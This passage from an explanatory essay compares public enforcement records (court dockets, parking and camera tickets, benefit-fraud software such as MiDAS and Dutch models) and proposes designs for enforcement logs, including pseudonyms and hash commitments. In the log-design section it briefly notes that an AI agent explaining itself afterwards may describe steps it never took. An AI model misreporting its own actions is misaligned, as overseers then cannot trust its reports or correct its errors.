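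The department also conducts the review after a lock-out. In some towns the administrator is the police chief, and several chiefs have lost their jobs or faced charges over their own searches. Langley told the Post that he hopes mayors and city managers will arrange regular audits or outside supervision, but the new rules don't require either.

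## Court dockets: the oldest public record of enforcement decisions

A court docket is a running list of everything the parties file and the judge orders in one case. England's royal courts were already keeping rolls of their cases in the 1190s. A judge who decides a disputed case usually has to explain the decision in writing, on a record that the losing side and the public can read, whereas an officer searching Flock's cameras could enter only "investigation" as the reason.

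In 1979 a CBS correspondent and a press group sued for the FBI's file on Charles Medico, whose family company a state commission had linked to organised crime. The suit ended ten years later with the U.S. Supreme Court's *U. S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989). Its record contains much more than the entry for the suspended photographer:

| | Medico case | Photographer's suspension |
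|---|---|---|
| Parties | All named | Not named |
| Arguments | Both sides' | None from the user |
| Decider | Justice Stevens, writing for seven justices | Software, version not given |
| Reasons | An opinion of about 30 pages | One stock sentence |
| Appeals | Two lower-court rulings and how each fared | Not shown |

The opinion sets out the journalists' argument before rejecting it, so a reader can disagree with the result. Most cases leave a less detailed record, since civil suits tend to settle and most American criminal convictions come from guilty pleas.

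### Judges with shares in the companies before them

Since 1974, federal law has barred American judges from hearing a case if they, their spouse or their minor children have any interest, "however small", in one of the parties (ABA Journal, *131 federal judges oversaw cases involving companies*). Dockets name the companies in each case and judges' annual financial disclosures name their shares, so anyone who has the two records can look for companies that appear in both. But the disclosures were hard to get. Free Law Project, a non-profit that runs free legal databases, began requesting them in 2017 and later gave the Wall Street Journal a preview of its collection, according to WisBlawg (2021).

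In September 2021 the newspaper reported that 131 judges had heard 685 cases between 2010 and 2018 involving companies in which they or their families owned shares. About two-thirds of federal district judges had disclosed individual shares, and nearly one in five of those judges had heard at least one such case, according to the extract in Immigration Courtside's *ETHICS*.

This study led to action in individual cases, unlike the studies of Europe's moderation database. By the time the article appeared, 56 judges had told court clerks to notify the parties in 329 lawsuits, so new judges might take over and reverse rulings. By April 2022, the number of known cases had passed 1,000 and judges had notified the parties in 836, according to a speech in the Congressional Record's *Courthouse Ethics and Transparency Act* (2022). The act, which became law that May, requires the courts to post each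 judge's disclosures online within 90 days in a searchable, downloadable form. It also requires judges to report share trades during the year.

About two-thirds of the judges' rulings on contested motions favoured their own or their family's financial interests. That figure means little without a comparison, because large companies may also win most contested motions before judges who own no shares in them. The newspaper found no evidence that judges were deliberately ruling to enrich themselves, according to the website of Darrell Issa, a congressman who backed the reform.

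The comparison worked because the rule is mechanical. A reader who finds the same company in both records has probably found a violation and doesn't have to decide who should have won the case. Immigration Courtside points out that court administrators, who already held both records, could have made the same comparison, and that the law firm Jones Day had an automated system for spotting conflicts three decades earlier.

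### Filings that cite invented cases

Outsiders can also check the citations in a filing, because a real citation leads to a published decision. In 2023 a judge in Manhattan penalised two lawyers for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, has collected such incidents since April 2025. His database held 2,334 incidents by 23 November 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, as Hicks reports in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (2026).

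Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material. This excludes mere accusations, but also any fake that neither the judge nor the opponent noticed. Its coverage is best for the United States, where court information is easier to get.

Charlotin's count fell from 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He mainly credits better AI models and tools. By late November he had logged only 117 for the fourth quarter, or about two a day. Ochsner's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* had reported five or six a day the previous December. The fourth-quarter count may rise as he finds more of the recent decisions. Judges may also have stopped mentioning every fake they see.

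Charlotin thinks there aren't that many cases, all things considered, but courts have still responded. A federal appeals court has cited his database by name, and in May 2026 Florida's Supreme Court began requiring filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). The database covers mistakes by people who appear before judges, so it can't show how often judges are wrong.

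### The price of reading a docket

The federal courts keep their filings on one website, PACER, which charges 10 cents a page, up to $3 a document. It waives the bill for anyone who runs up $30 or less in a quarter. That is enough for a curious resident, but 10,000 documents of ten pages each would cost a researcher $10,000. PACER users can search by party or case number but not by the words inside filings, so they can't search for briefs that mention facial recognition. The vast majority of American cases are in state courts, which have their own systems, and some of these show documents only on a computer in the courthouse.

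Free Law Project helps people avoid the fees through its browser extension, RECAP. When a user buys a document from PACER, RECAP sends a copy to a free archive, whose text anyone can search on the group's CourtListener site. The archive depends heavily on what people have already bought, so it covers famous cases better than obscure ones. CourtListener also has opinions from state courts, and Hicks writes that it will soon add dockets and filings from courts in five states.

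Judges can seal a document or a whole case, for instance to protect a child, an informant or a trade secret. But courts usually number their cases, and the filings within each case, in order, so a sealed item often leaves a visible gap in the numbering. Readers of Europe's moderation database have no such sign that an entry is missing.

### Medico's file and practical obscurity

Fees and trips to the courthouse keep readers out, but they also protect the people named in the files. Journalists who wanted the FBI's file on a man named Medico argued that he had almost no privacy interest in a list of arrests and convictions that were already public. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, citing a "vast difference" between records that someone might find by searching courthouses and police stations across the country and a computerised summary in one place. The government called the protection that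 Medico would lose "practical obscurity". The FBI held such summaries on more than 24 million people, and the Court noted that some contained errors or information about other people with similar names.

The ruling interpreted the Freedom of Information Act and did not close any court's own files. The Court reasoned in part that a person's criminal record reveals little about how the government behaves. This is fair for one record but less convincing for a million, which together could show whom the police arrest and whom they leave alone.

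The opinion also cites an earlier dispute over records similar to an action log. The Air Force Academy posted summaries of its honour-code cases on 40 squadron notice boards, usually without names, and law students at New York University asked for copies. In 1976 the Court allowed a judge to release redacted versions, but warned that former classmates might still recognise a cadet from the details. A moderation log as detailed as the audit trail Citron wanted would carry the same risk.

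### Tenants who can't shake off a filing

When a landlord files an eviction case, the tenant's name usually enters the docket before a judge has looked at the claim. Screening companies collect these filings in bulk and sell reports to other landlords, some of whom turn down anyone with a filing, even a tenant who won. *Inaccuracies in Eviction Records* (Porton, Gromis and Desmond, 2021) examined 3.6 million eviction records from twelve states and found that, on average, 22 percent were unclear about how the case ended or misrepresented the tenant's history.

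A court can remove a record from public view by expunging or sealing it, but it can't recall the copies that companies have already made. In 2023 two federal regulators accused TransUnion's tenant-screening business of, among other things, reporting eviction cases that courts had sealed. The company agreed to pay $15 million.

Expungement may still help. Prescott and Starr (2020) found that people in Michigan who had a conviction expunged were earning about 22 percent more within a year. Some of them may have applied because their lives were already improving, but the result suggests that private copies don't cancel the whole benefit.

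California instead keeps most eviction cases from the public for 60 days, and then opens only those the landlord has won by then. This protects tenants who win, but it makes it harder for outsiders to spot a landlord who keeps filing baseless cases. An agency that names people accused of benefit fraud could similarly wait until they have had a chance to appeal.

### France's ban on profiling judges

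French courts remove the names of private individuals from the decisions they publish, but in principle keep those of judges, clerks and lawyers, according to AHJUCAF's *Numérisation et anonymisation des arrêts* (2025). But since March 2019, it has been a crime to reuse the identity of a judge or clerk to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict how they do their job. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a fine of €300,000.

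A study of asylum cases helped to provoke the ban. In 2016 the lawyer Michaël Benesty used machine learning to compare judges' decisions and found that some rejected almost every request while others rejected few. In Verfassungsblog's *France Criminalises Research on Judges* (2019), Malcolm Langford and Mikael Rask Madsen consider this compelling evidence of bias because the sample was large and the courts assigned cases at random.

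Distributing claims at random gives each judge a similar mix of strong and weak claims, so their rejection rates can be compared. Suppose a court rejects 60 percent of claims, and one judge has decided 200 of them. Chance alone would normally keep that judge's rejection rate between 53 and 67 percent, so a rate of 95 percent would need another explanation. But the comparison can't show whether the harsh judge or the lenient one is applying the law correctly.

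The ban's sponsors wanted to stop rankings that labelled one judge harsher than another, or more likely to side with women, as Terlier, Forteza and colleagues (2018) explain in *Amendement n° 1425*. Judges' unions feared that litigants would seek out favourable courts or try to have particular judges removed from their cases. They also expected the media and court managers to pressure judges who stood out. One union disagreed and said judges should not hide. Benesty, who blogs as pommedeterresautee, writes in *Rapport Cadiet to Article 33* that he never meant to score judges, and that their names did not improve his model.

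Langford and Madsen object that the wording is broad enough to cover ordinary legal scholarship as well as commercial profiling. The unions' worry about pressure is reasonable when a judge stands out because of unusual cases, but some pressure towards the average might be an improvement when the outcome of similar claims depends on which judge hears them.

One French analytics company expected to get round the ban by studying courts instead of judges, according to ABA Journal's *France bans publishing of judicial analytics and prompts criminal penalty*. But court averages can hide the differences between judges that Benesty found. If two judges with equal caseloads reject 95 and 25 percent of claims, their court has the same average rejection rate as one where both reject 60 percent.

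In 2025 two unions, UNSA-SJ and USM (2025), asked the justice minister to remove all judges' and clerks' names from published decisions, citing threats against staff. A 2026 bill included such a plan, but deputies adopted an amendment to delete it. K/Bidi, Castor and colleagues (2026) argued in *Amendement n° 26* that well-funded companies could rebuild the missing information, while ordinary citizens and independent researchers would lose it.

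### Docket features for decisions made by the million

America's federal district courts receive roughly 400,000 new cases a year. Platforms send that many statements to Europe's moderation database in about half an hour. Spending five minutes hearing both sides of each one would take about 219,000 people working eight-hour shifts every day. Platforms can therefore hear both sides before deciding, and have a person write the reasons, in only a small share of cases.

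Even courts drop these features when they have too many cases. In American debt-collection suits, fewer than one defendant in ten has a lawyer, and collectors win more than 70 percent of cases by default, according to a 2020 report by the Pew Charitable Trusts. The docket in such a case lists the parties and the result but hardly any argument.

A judge's reasons matter partly because an opponent can attack them and a higher court can overturn them. Software could easily write a long opinion for every suspension, but an opinion that nobody contests would be little better than the stock sentence.

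A platform could keep something closer to a full docket for decisions that users dispute outside the company. Appeals Centre Europe received 43,000 disputes in a year, a caseload that a court system might handle. The centre could publish redacted rulings with both sides' arguments, except where the platform refuses to supply the content.

Other features would work for every decision. A platform could number its actions consecutively, give each user the number of their entry, and record any appeal or reversal in the same place. It could also name the decider, which for software means the model and version. A classifier has no career or family to protect, so most of the French unions' objections would apply only to human moderators. If a platform randomly divided posts between two versions of its software, readers could compare the versions' removal rates much as Benesty compared judges.

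## Automated tickets and benefit-fraud detectors: published case records compared with secret ones

A parking ticket records a place, a time and a rule, so a stranger can often check it against a map years later. Ben Wellington, who taught statistics at the Pratt Institute in New York, did this in 2016. He sometimes parked in front of a mid-block pedestrian ramp on his street in Brooklyn, where the kerb slopes down to the road but there is no crosswalk. The city had made this legal by 2009, but he still got tickets for it. He downloaded the city's public parking-ticket records and ranked the addresses where drivers had most often paid tickets for blocking a ramp.

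Parking was legal at the top address, which had produced more than $48,000 in fines in two and a half years. Wellington found 1,966 places with at least five such tickets, picked 30 at random and looked them up on Google Maps. Parking appeared to be legal at all 30. With a sample that small, it could still have been illegal at about one in ten of the 1,966 places. Together, the 1,966 places produced about $1.7 million in fines a year.

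The police admitted the mistake. The Village Voice reports that traffic agents had heard about the new rule but patrol officers apparently had not. The department sent every officer a training message and alerted the commanders of the worst precincts. Drivers who had already paid probably could not get their money back.

Larry Berezin, a retired lawyer who helps drivers contest tickets, had raised the problem with the Daily News in 2011, before Wellington noticed it, and judges were dismissing these tickets for drivers who brought proof. Each dismissal corrected one ticket but not the officers' misunderstanding. The public file let Wellington show how common the error was, and the police responded within weeks.

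### Half a million doubtful parking tickets

Wellington checked addresses by eye. Henricks, Poulos and colleagues (2022), in *475,106 Mistakes*, used other public records to check 3.6 million Chicago parking tickets from 2012 to 2018. The tickets were for breaking seven rules that apply only at certain times or places. The researchers compared street-cleaning tickets with the cleaning schedule, residents-only tickets with the map of permit zones, and snow tickets with the records of when ploughs went out. By this test, the city had issued 13.2 percent of the tickets when or where the restriction did not apply. Drivers contested only 7 percent of those.

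Police officers wrote 18.5 percent of the tickets but made 24.8 percent of the errors. Their error rate was about 18 percent, compared with about 12 percent for the city's parking staff.

Some of the 475,106 drivers had probably broken a rule anyway. The total includes 38,292 expired-meter tickets that charged the higher downtown rate outside downtown, and many of those meters may really have expired. The method also assumes the city's schedules and permits are correct, although a crew might have cleaned a street on a different day than planned. But the largest group, 313,983 street-cleaning tickets, includes some from months when Chicago schedules no cleaning.

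### Chicago's red-light cameras

The Chicago Tribune used a similar file to look for sudden changes. In March 2013 it asked the city for every red-light camera ticket, and it received them that September after legal wrangling. Reporters charted more than four million tickets by camera and day. *Red Light Cameras Tag Thousands for Undeserved Tickets*, Government Technology's reprint of the resulting article, describes more than 13,000 questionable tickets at 12 intersections.

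The camera at 119th and Halsted streets, for example, had averaged fewer than three tickets a day for years. For 52 days in 2011 it averaged 33, and then the number dropped again. Chicago drivers normally lost more than 90 percent of their appeals, but 109 of the 242 who appealed during this spike won, almost all because the hearing officer decided the car had stopped. Employees of two companies were supposed to have reviewed each video before the ticket went out.

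City officials had not known about the spikes. They told the newspaper nobody had changed the cameras' trigger speed, which is how fast a car must approach before the camera starts recording. They also said a random check of 300 videos had found no wrong tickets, but they refused to release the videos because state law made them confidential.

Three months after the article, the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Red-Light Camera Program Review* (2014) contradicted the first of these statements. The trigger speed at 119th and Halsted had fallen from 15 miles per hour to as low as 5, which produced 1,618 extra tickets.

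At the intersection of Kimball, Lincoln and McCormick, the detector in the right-turn lane had been broken for years, and tickets spiked on the few days when it worked. The camera may have missed as many as 45,444 violations in four and a half years. Its tickets also recorded the length of the yellow light, which seemed to drop from four seconds to three during the spike. Experts told the Tribune that a shorter yellow would lead to more tickets, but the inspector general ruled out yellow-light length as a cause.

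Daily ticket counts alone would not have shown a reader which camera was oversensitive and which had briefly started working. That would have required the trigger speed for each ticket and a record of when each detector was out of order. The city never explained the spikes at nine of the 12 intersections in the inspector general's review, partly because the contractor's maintenance records were missing.

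Chicago agreed to review 9,000 of the tickets if the drivers asked, and to refund any that were unwarranted, according to ABC7 Chicago's *City agrees to review 9,000 red light tickets* (2014). The city also put its violation data online and set up a system to flag unusual numbers of tickets almost immediately.

### Whom the cameras ticket

Ticket files can also reveal unequal treatment, although the result depends on what readers compare the tickets with. In 2022 the news organisation ProPublica reported that households in Chicago's majority Black and Latino ZIP codes received camera tickets at about twice the rate of households in white areas. In 2020 the rate in Black neighbourhoods was three times as high, according to Ionescu's (2022) summary, *Chicago Traffic Cameras Issue Most Tickets to Black and Latino Drivers*. City officials had known of such a gap since at least April 2020, when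 two professors showed them early research, according to *Traffic Cameras in Chicago Disproportionately Ticket Black and Latino Motorists* in The Wire.

A later study used mobile phone location data to estimate who was driving on each road. It found that cameras ticketed Black drivers only slightly more often than their share of the traffic would predict, according to UIC Today's *Black drivers stopped by police more than ticketed by speed cameras*. The Chicago Tribune's *Black Chicago drivers more likely to be stopped by police* (2024) reports that on a street where half the drivers were white, white drivers received just under half of the camera tickets but accounted for fewer than 20 percent of police stops.

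Both findings can be true. ProPublica calculated tickets per household, which shows where the fines fall, while the later study calculated tickets per driver on the road, which shows whether the cameras treat passing cars alike. Cameras that treat all cars alike will still produce more tickets per household in Black neighbourhoods if residents there drive more often on roads with cameras or on roads that encourage speeding.

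### New York's bus cameras

New York also has AI cameras on its buses, which detect vehicles that block bus lanes. Hayden AI's software wrongly ticketed about 800 vehicles because of a "programming error". About 3,000 other drivers received tickets during a 60-day period when they should have received only warnings. A driver named Han got about a dozen tickets and had little success fighting them in court. A flurry of apology letters arrived after he went to a local television station, according to OPB's *Transit systems turn to AI-powered cameras to catch drivers* (2025).

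The authorities reversed all 3,800 tickets and promised refunds. New York says a person reviews each of the more than 40,000 violations its automated cameras record each day. Jalopnik's *New York City's $83 Million AI Bus Cameras* reports that the city would not say how many reviewers it employs or how they missed these errors.

Outsiders could have found the 3,000 early tickets without seeing the photographs. The MTA announces when fines begin on each route, as in *Automated Camera Enforcement Fines Begin Friday, June 12* (2026). With the route and date of each ticket, a short program could list every fine issued too early. The other 800 would have been harder to find, because a reader would need the image and a map of the parking rules.

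None of these ticket files shows unpunished violations. *Eye in the Sky* tried to fill that gap by comparing New York's records of illegal parking complaints with footage from city street cameras. It reports that over five days, police closed 291 of 558 complaints while the cars were still parked illegally, and recorded only 16 tickets.

### Connecticut's tickets with no match

Connecticut state police must report the race of each driver they stop to a database that researchers use to look for racial profiling. Hearst Connecticut Media reported that four troopers had invented hundreds of tickets, apparently to look more productive and win better assignments. No driver could complain about an invented ticket, because nobody had received it.

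Auditors from the Connecticut Racial Profiling Prohibition Project compared more than 800,000 infraction records from 2014 to 2021 with the records of the court system that processes real tickets. In June 2023, they reported that 25,966 had no match and that more than 58,000 might be false, according to CT Mirror. The unmatched records were more likely to describe white drivers, while court tickets missing from the profiling database were more likely to involve Black or Hispanic drivers. Together, these errors would have made police stops look less racially skewed than they were.

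The higher figure includes about 32,000 records with only a weak match. Another 52,000 seemed to be repeat entries for the same stop, according to the ACLU of Connecticut's *New Report on False State Police Ticket Records Raises Questions and Concerns* (2024). Putting the same ticket number in both databases would probably have resolved most of the weak matches and exposed the duplicates automatically.

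A second investigation, which the governor commissioned, concluded in early 2024 that 74 of the 81 active officers under suspicion probably had not falsified anything on purpose. Careless data entry, dispatchers' mistakes and faulty equipment could explain most of the gaps. The police union's lawyer, a former trooper, had 224 real tickets missing from the profiling database. He said he wrote many of his tickets by hand and relied on dispatchers to enter the details.

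The investigators referred six troopers and one constable to internal affairs, and the police's own review added seven troopers and two constables, according to the State of Connecticut (2024). CT Mirror reports that federal prosecutors closed their inquiry that summer without bringing charges.

The later findings weaken the evidence of deliberate fraud, but most of the discrepancies remain. The audit had not tried to establish intent. The ACLU of Connecticut asks why most of the errors came from only four of the state's 12 police troops if all officers had the same training and equipment. The second investigation did not examine whether officers had deliberately left stops out of the database, so the missing records of Black and Hispanic drivers remain unexplained.

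### How errors in Michigan's fraud software surfaced

Benefit agencies rarely publish records of individual fraud decisions, even without names. From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment claims system, MiDAS, flagged 53,633 cases of fraud. The state later reviewed 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965, or 93 percent, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017).

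The reviewed cases were those the software had decided by itself, not a random sample, so the 93 percent error rate doesn't apply to all 53,633. Government Technology reported a lower but still significant error rate for around 28,000 further findings that involved some human work.

One claimant, Martin, had a part-time job that paid her every two weeks. The state asked for weekly earnings, so she reported half of each paycheck for each week. Her employer reported what she had actually earned each week, and MiDAS classified the difference as fraud on her part without human review. Northern Express reports that she learned the details of the accusation only at the end of a year-and-a-half dispute.

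Claimants, their lawyers and auditors uncovered the problem. In 2016 Michigan's Auditor General found that only 8 percent of the fraud findings were upheld on appeal, and that the agency had never notified many of the people it accused. The accused had 30 days to object, after which the state could take up to four times the amount of the alleged fraud from their wages or tax refunds, according to Michigan Public (2016). The reversal rate on appeal usually overstates an enforcer's error rate, but here the two were close because almost every automated decision was wrong.

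According to The Guardian, the state reviewed the 22,427 cases after federal officials, including a Michigan congressman, raised concerns. By then the state had been using the software to accuse people of fraud for almost two years. A public log would have helped explain the errors, but monthly totals of fraud findings and successful appeals would have been enough to show that something was wrong.

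### Three Dutch systems

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal took much longer to emerge. The tax authority used a model that scored applications for risk and gave higher scores to applicants without Dutch nationality. Officials who reviewed the highest-scoring applications did not see what had caused the score, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). Parents who made a small mistake, such as failing to prove part of their own contribution, often had to repay a whole year's benefit, which could be tens of thousands of euros.

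Parents who asked for their files received pages of blacked-out text. A lawyer for some of the families, the national ombudsman, two members of parliament and reporters at Trouw and RTL Nieuws pieced the story together over several years. The government resigned in January 2021, and the state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

Rotterdam used a machine-learning model from 2017 to 2021 to choose which welfare recipients to investigate. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED eventually obtained the model from the city through freedom-of-information requests. They ran it on invented people, changing one characteristic at a time, and published their analysis in March 2023. Being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch could each raise a person's score. The files also turned out to contain the training data, from 12,707 earlier investigations.

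Rotterdam's benefit-fraud model used 315 pieces of information about a person, including caseworkers' opinions on things like appearance. For some of these opinions, the model recorded only whether a caseworker had written a comment, so praise and criticism had the same effect. The city stopped using the model in 2021, the year its audit office warned that the model could produce biased results.

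Amsterdam tried to avoid these problems with Smart Check, a model that used 15 characteristics to select welfare applications for closer investigation. Early tests showed a bias against people without Dutch nationality, which developers reduced by giving some training cases more weight. In a 2023 pilot on real applications, however, the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. Amsterdam ended the project that November. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and Trouw reported this in 2025, after the city shared its evaluations with them.

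The faults in the four systems would have needed different records to expose them:

| System | Fields that would have exposed faults sooner | What no log would show |
|---|---|---|
| MiDAS | Both pay figures and the weeks they cover, human review, result of any appeal | Whether a claimant meant to deceive |
| Childcare benefits | Size of the parent's mistake beside the sum demanded, reason for the check | Whether the all-or-nothing rule was just |
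| Rotterdam | Score, main factors behind it, result of the investigation | What the model learned from unrepresentative training cases |
| Smart Check | Whether software or a caseworker flagged the application, result of the investigation | Whether a city should score applicants for suspicion at all |

In the childcare case, a log that recorded only whether each decision was lawful would have reassured readers for years. The highest Dutch administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019, so most of the demands would have appeared lawful. Recording the sums would have revealed more, because a reader who saw a €200 mistake next to a demand for €10,000 could have objected without knowing any Dutch law.

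Bias is harder to find in a log of investigations. Suppose Rotterdam's log had shown that 60 percent of the people it investigated were women. Readers would need to know what share of benefit recipients were women, and how often men and women broke the rules. To learn the second, the city would have to investigate some people at random, because records of the people the model selected don't show how often everyone else broke the rules. Amsterdam had planned to compare Smart Check with its caseworkers, which is largely how it learned that the system was failing.

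### Why agencies keep the records secret

Agencies defend secrecy mainly by citing claimants' privacy and the risk of evasion. The privacy argument is strong. A parking ticket reveals that a car was on a street, but a welfare record can reveal someone's income, illness, debts and relationships. In a small town, a date and an amount might identify the person even without a name. A false accusation of fraud could then keep harming a claimant long after it was made, much as eviction filings harm tenants. But privacy does not justify withholding a claimant's own file from her, which the Dutch tax authority effectively did.

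SyRI was a Dutch government system that combined data from several agencies to look for benefit and tax fraud. In a court case about the system, the government refused to disclose the risk model, arguing that people could adjust their behaviour to evade it. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because nobody outside the government could check how the system worked.

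In 2024, after a freedom-of-information request from the Public Law Project, a legal charity, the British Department for Work and Pensions released an internal analysis showing that its model for vetting claims for benefit advances picked out some groups more than others. The department withheld much of the detail, including which groups, saying that fraudsters could exploit it.

This is one of the two kinds of gaming that theory predicts, but its seriousness depends on the factor. A claimant who learns that the software looks for several claims from one bank account can open another account. She can't easily change her age, sex or nationality, so publishing those factors would give fraudsters little help. These are also the factors most likely to involve discrimination. An agency could therefore disclose them and keep the bank-account check secret. Michigan had little to protect in a case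 like Martin's, since people already know that the state compares the pay they report with the pay their employer reports.

### What the law now requires

The Netherlands has had a national algorithm register since December 2022, building on earlier ones such as Amsterdam's. Britain's equivalent, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, became mandatory for central government departments in February 2024. Both rest mainly on government policy rather than statute. Compliance in Britain was slow at first, and a parliamentary committee counted only 33 published records in January 2025.

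A register entry listing the characteristics the childcare model used might have prompted questions about nationality years earlier. But a register would not have helped anyone find the claimants whose pay MiDAS had misread, because registers don't record individual cases.

The EU's AI Act requires records of what individual systems do but gives the public no right to read them. It classes software that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim essential benefits as high-risk. Such software must log events automatically while it runs, and the agency using it must keep any logs it controls for at least six months. Regulators can demand the logs, and people affected by a decision can ask the agency to explain the software's role in it.

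The Act also creates an EU database where developers must register most high-risk systems and public authorities must register their use of them. Most entries will be public, but those for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control will go into a section that only the European Commission and certain national authorities can read. The public section will not include individual decisions.

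An amendment in 2026 moved the start of the high-risk rules for these uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and in practice registration will start then too. For systems already in use by that date, public authorities generally have until August 2030 to comply. Even after that, the six-month minimum for keeping logs could be too short for someone in Martin's position. Unless another law required the agency to keep its logs longer, it could delete them a year before she won her case.

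## Design features that decide whether a log works

Suppose that an AI agent, and not a simple classifier, had suspended the photographer. It noticed her login from a new city and her changed password, then searched for accounts linked to hers. A known fraudster had used the same hotel's network that week, so the agent concluded that one person controlled both accounts and suspended them. Europe's database would still show a stock sentence about account hijacking. An entry like this one would tell a reader much more:

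| Field | Entry | Error it can expose | Whom it can endanger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry number | 48,207 for 3 March 2026 | A missing entry | Nobody |
| Subject | User K7QF2 | Repeated action against one person | The user, if someone links the code to her |
| Rule and version | Account security rule 4, in force since 1 February 2026 | A rule applied before it took effect | Nobody, if the rule is public |
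| Model and version | Enforcement agent 3.1 | A jump in mistakes after an update | The platform's users, if fraudsters know that version's weaknesses |
| Evidence relied on | New city, new password, hotel network shared with a fraudster | An innocent explanation that the agent missed | The user, whose movements it reveals |
| Tools used | Login history, search for linked accounts; payment check not run | A skipped or mistaken step | The platform's users, if fraudsters learn how to avoid detection |
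| Human involvement | None before the suspension | A software decision labelled as human | The reviewer, if the log gives a name |
| Action | Suspension of two accounts | A penalty out of proportion to the evidence | The user, if readers assume she is guilty |
| Appeal outcome | Reversed on 9 March because the accounts were unrelated | A rule or version that often loses on appeal | Users who lost or never appealed, for the same reason |

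The tools field shows that the agent went wrong by not running a payment check, which would have found two people with different cards. The platform should fill in this field from a record of the agent's tool calls, as the 2026 prototypes do, because an agent that explains itself afterwards may describe steps it never took.

A log's entry for "human involvement" should record more than a yes or no. People supposedly reviewed Chicago's red-light videos and New York's bus-camera tickets before the fines went out. If the log also recorded how long each reviewer spent, readers could spot someone who approved 300 suspensions in an hour, or one every 12 seconds.

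Some errors don't show up in single entries. Readers would have needed a log of system changes to spot the lower trigger speed of Chicago's camera at 119th and Halsted. Have I Been Flocked?'s *How to Request Audit Logs* describes such a log, which Flock's customers already have. It records who added a car to a watchlist, shared a camera network or created a user account. That log might have shown who set the alert on Bob Sklar's car in Indiana.

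A platform should publish only part of the model entry. The photographer could see everything in it about herself, and an approved auditor could see the evidence and tools. The public version could keep the remaining fields and give a broad category instead of the evidence.

### Redaction and stable pseudonyms

Redaction usually starts with deleting names and addresses. The publisher then has to check whether the remaining fields, such as the town, date and amount of a fraud finding, could together identify someone. A benefits office can replace these details with a region, a quarter and a range of amounts, widening each until many people fit every combination.

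Redaction can also remove the details that make a log useful. In a 2025 guide quoted by Have I Been Flocked?, Flock told agencies to consider redacting license plates, search reasons and case numbers from their logs. Outsiders had used the search reasons to find the protest searches, and the plates to find the stalking.

A stable pseudonym replaces a name or plate with the same code every time it appears. Joplin's residents needed to know that one officer had looked up the same two cars 542 times, but not whose cars they were. The public logs on some police departments' Flock pages already give each officer a code. They omit plates, so a reader can see if one officer runs a quarter of all searches, but not if he keeps looking for the same car. Giving each plate a stable code would let readers see those repeated searches.

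But anyone who identifies one entry can follow its code through the whole log. A neighbour who saw the police stop a car might find the search from that minute, and then every other search for the same car. Changing all the codes every few months would limit the damage, but it would also hide an officer who looked up his former girlfriend once a month.

### Delay, totals and restricted access

Delaying the publication of log entries protects investigations and people whose appeals are pending, but the delay needs a fixed end. Judge Stephen Smith has complained that American judges often seal surveillance orders temporarily and then forget about them. His complaints inspired the public log for such orders designed in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018). Smith proposed a public cover sheet for each order, giving the suspected crime, the kind of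 data and the length of the seal. Once the seal expired, anyone could ask for the document. An enforcer could likewise publish a bare entry at once, with the date on which the rest becomes public. Even a short delay can harm someone who needs the record immediately, as Marci Bakely needed the record of her former boyfriend's searches when she asked for a restraining order.

Totals protect individuals better, provided the numbers are large. If a village office reports two fraud findings one day and three the next, people will wonder who the third person is. Totals can also hide a pattern that affects only a few people. Frankle and colleagues therefore suggest also publishing how many cases exceed a threshold, such as the number of courts that issued more than ten orders to Google. A police department could publish a yearly count of cases in which one officer searched for the same plate more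 than 100 times. That count would have given outsiders in Joplin a reason to ask questions without revealing any plate. It would also include detectives who had good reasons for their searches, so somebody would still have to examine the cases.

Institutions can add up their figures without showing them to one another. Suppose one judge issued 7 orders and another issued 12. The first splits 7 into three shares, such as 52, −81 and 36, and sends one to each of three servers. The second does the same with 12, using 15, 40 and −43. Each server adds the two shares it received, giving 67, −41 and −7. These add up to 19, the correct total, and no server has seen either judge's figure. Real systems use a form of arithmetic in which a single share reveals nothing about the original number.

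Frankle and colleagues' design uses twelve servers for this computation, one for each regional appeals court. In a simulation with 1,000 judges, the servers took less than 20 seconds to compute a total, but much longer to compute thresholds. The method could suit the roughly 6,000 police agencies that hold Flock logs. A platform doesn't need it for its own records, which are already in one place.

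Restricting access to a log gives a lot of power to whoever approves its readers, as critics of Lumen's limits complain. In Frankle and colleagues' design, a member of the public can ask an agency to prove that it followed a particular rule. If the agency refuses, it must send the request to a judge, who can overrule the agency.

### Why hashing a licence plate doesn't hide it

If a police department replaced each license plate in its log with the plate's SHA-256 hash, an attacker could still recover every plate by hashing all possible plates and looking for matches. A seven-character plate made of letters and digits has 36⁷ possibilities, or about 78 billion. A machine that tests 10 billion hashes a second could check them all against every entry in the log in about eight seconds.

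The department can prevent this by attaching a long random value to the plate before hashing it and keeping that value secret. Frankle and colleagues use 256 random bits, which gives about 10⁷⁷ possible values. An attacker who guesses the right plate can't confirm the guess without also guessing the random value, and trying every value at 10 billion a second would take more than 10⁵⁹ years.

The resulting hash is a cryptographic commitment. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) compares commitments to sealed documents. Readers can't see what is inside, and the department can't change it. The department can open the commitment later by revealing the plate and the random value. Anyone can then hash the two together and compare the result with the log.

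The random values must stay secret. Websites commonly store a random "salt" next to each hashed password, but if a police department published its salts next to its hashed plates, an attacker would need only eight seconds for each entry, instead of eight seconds for the whole log.

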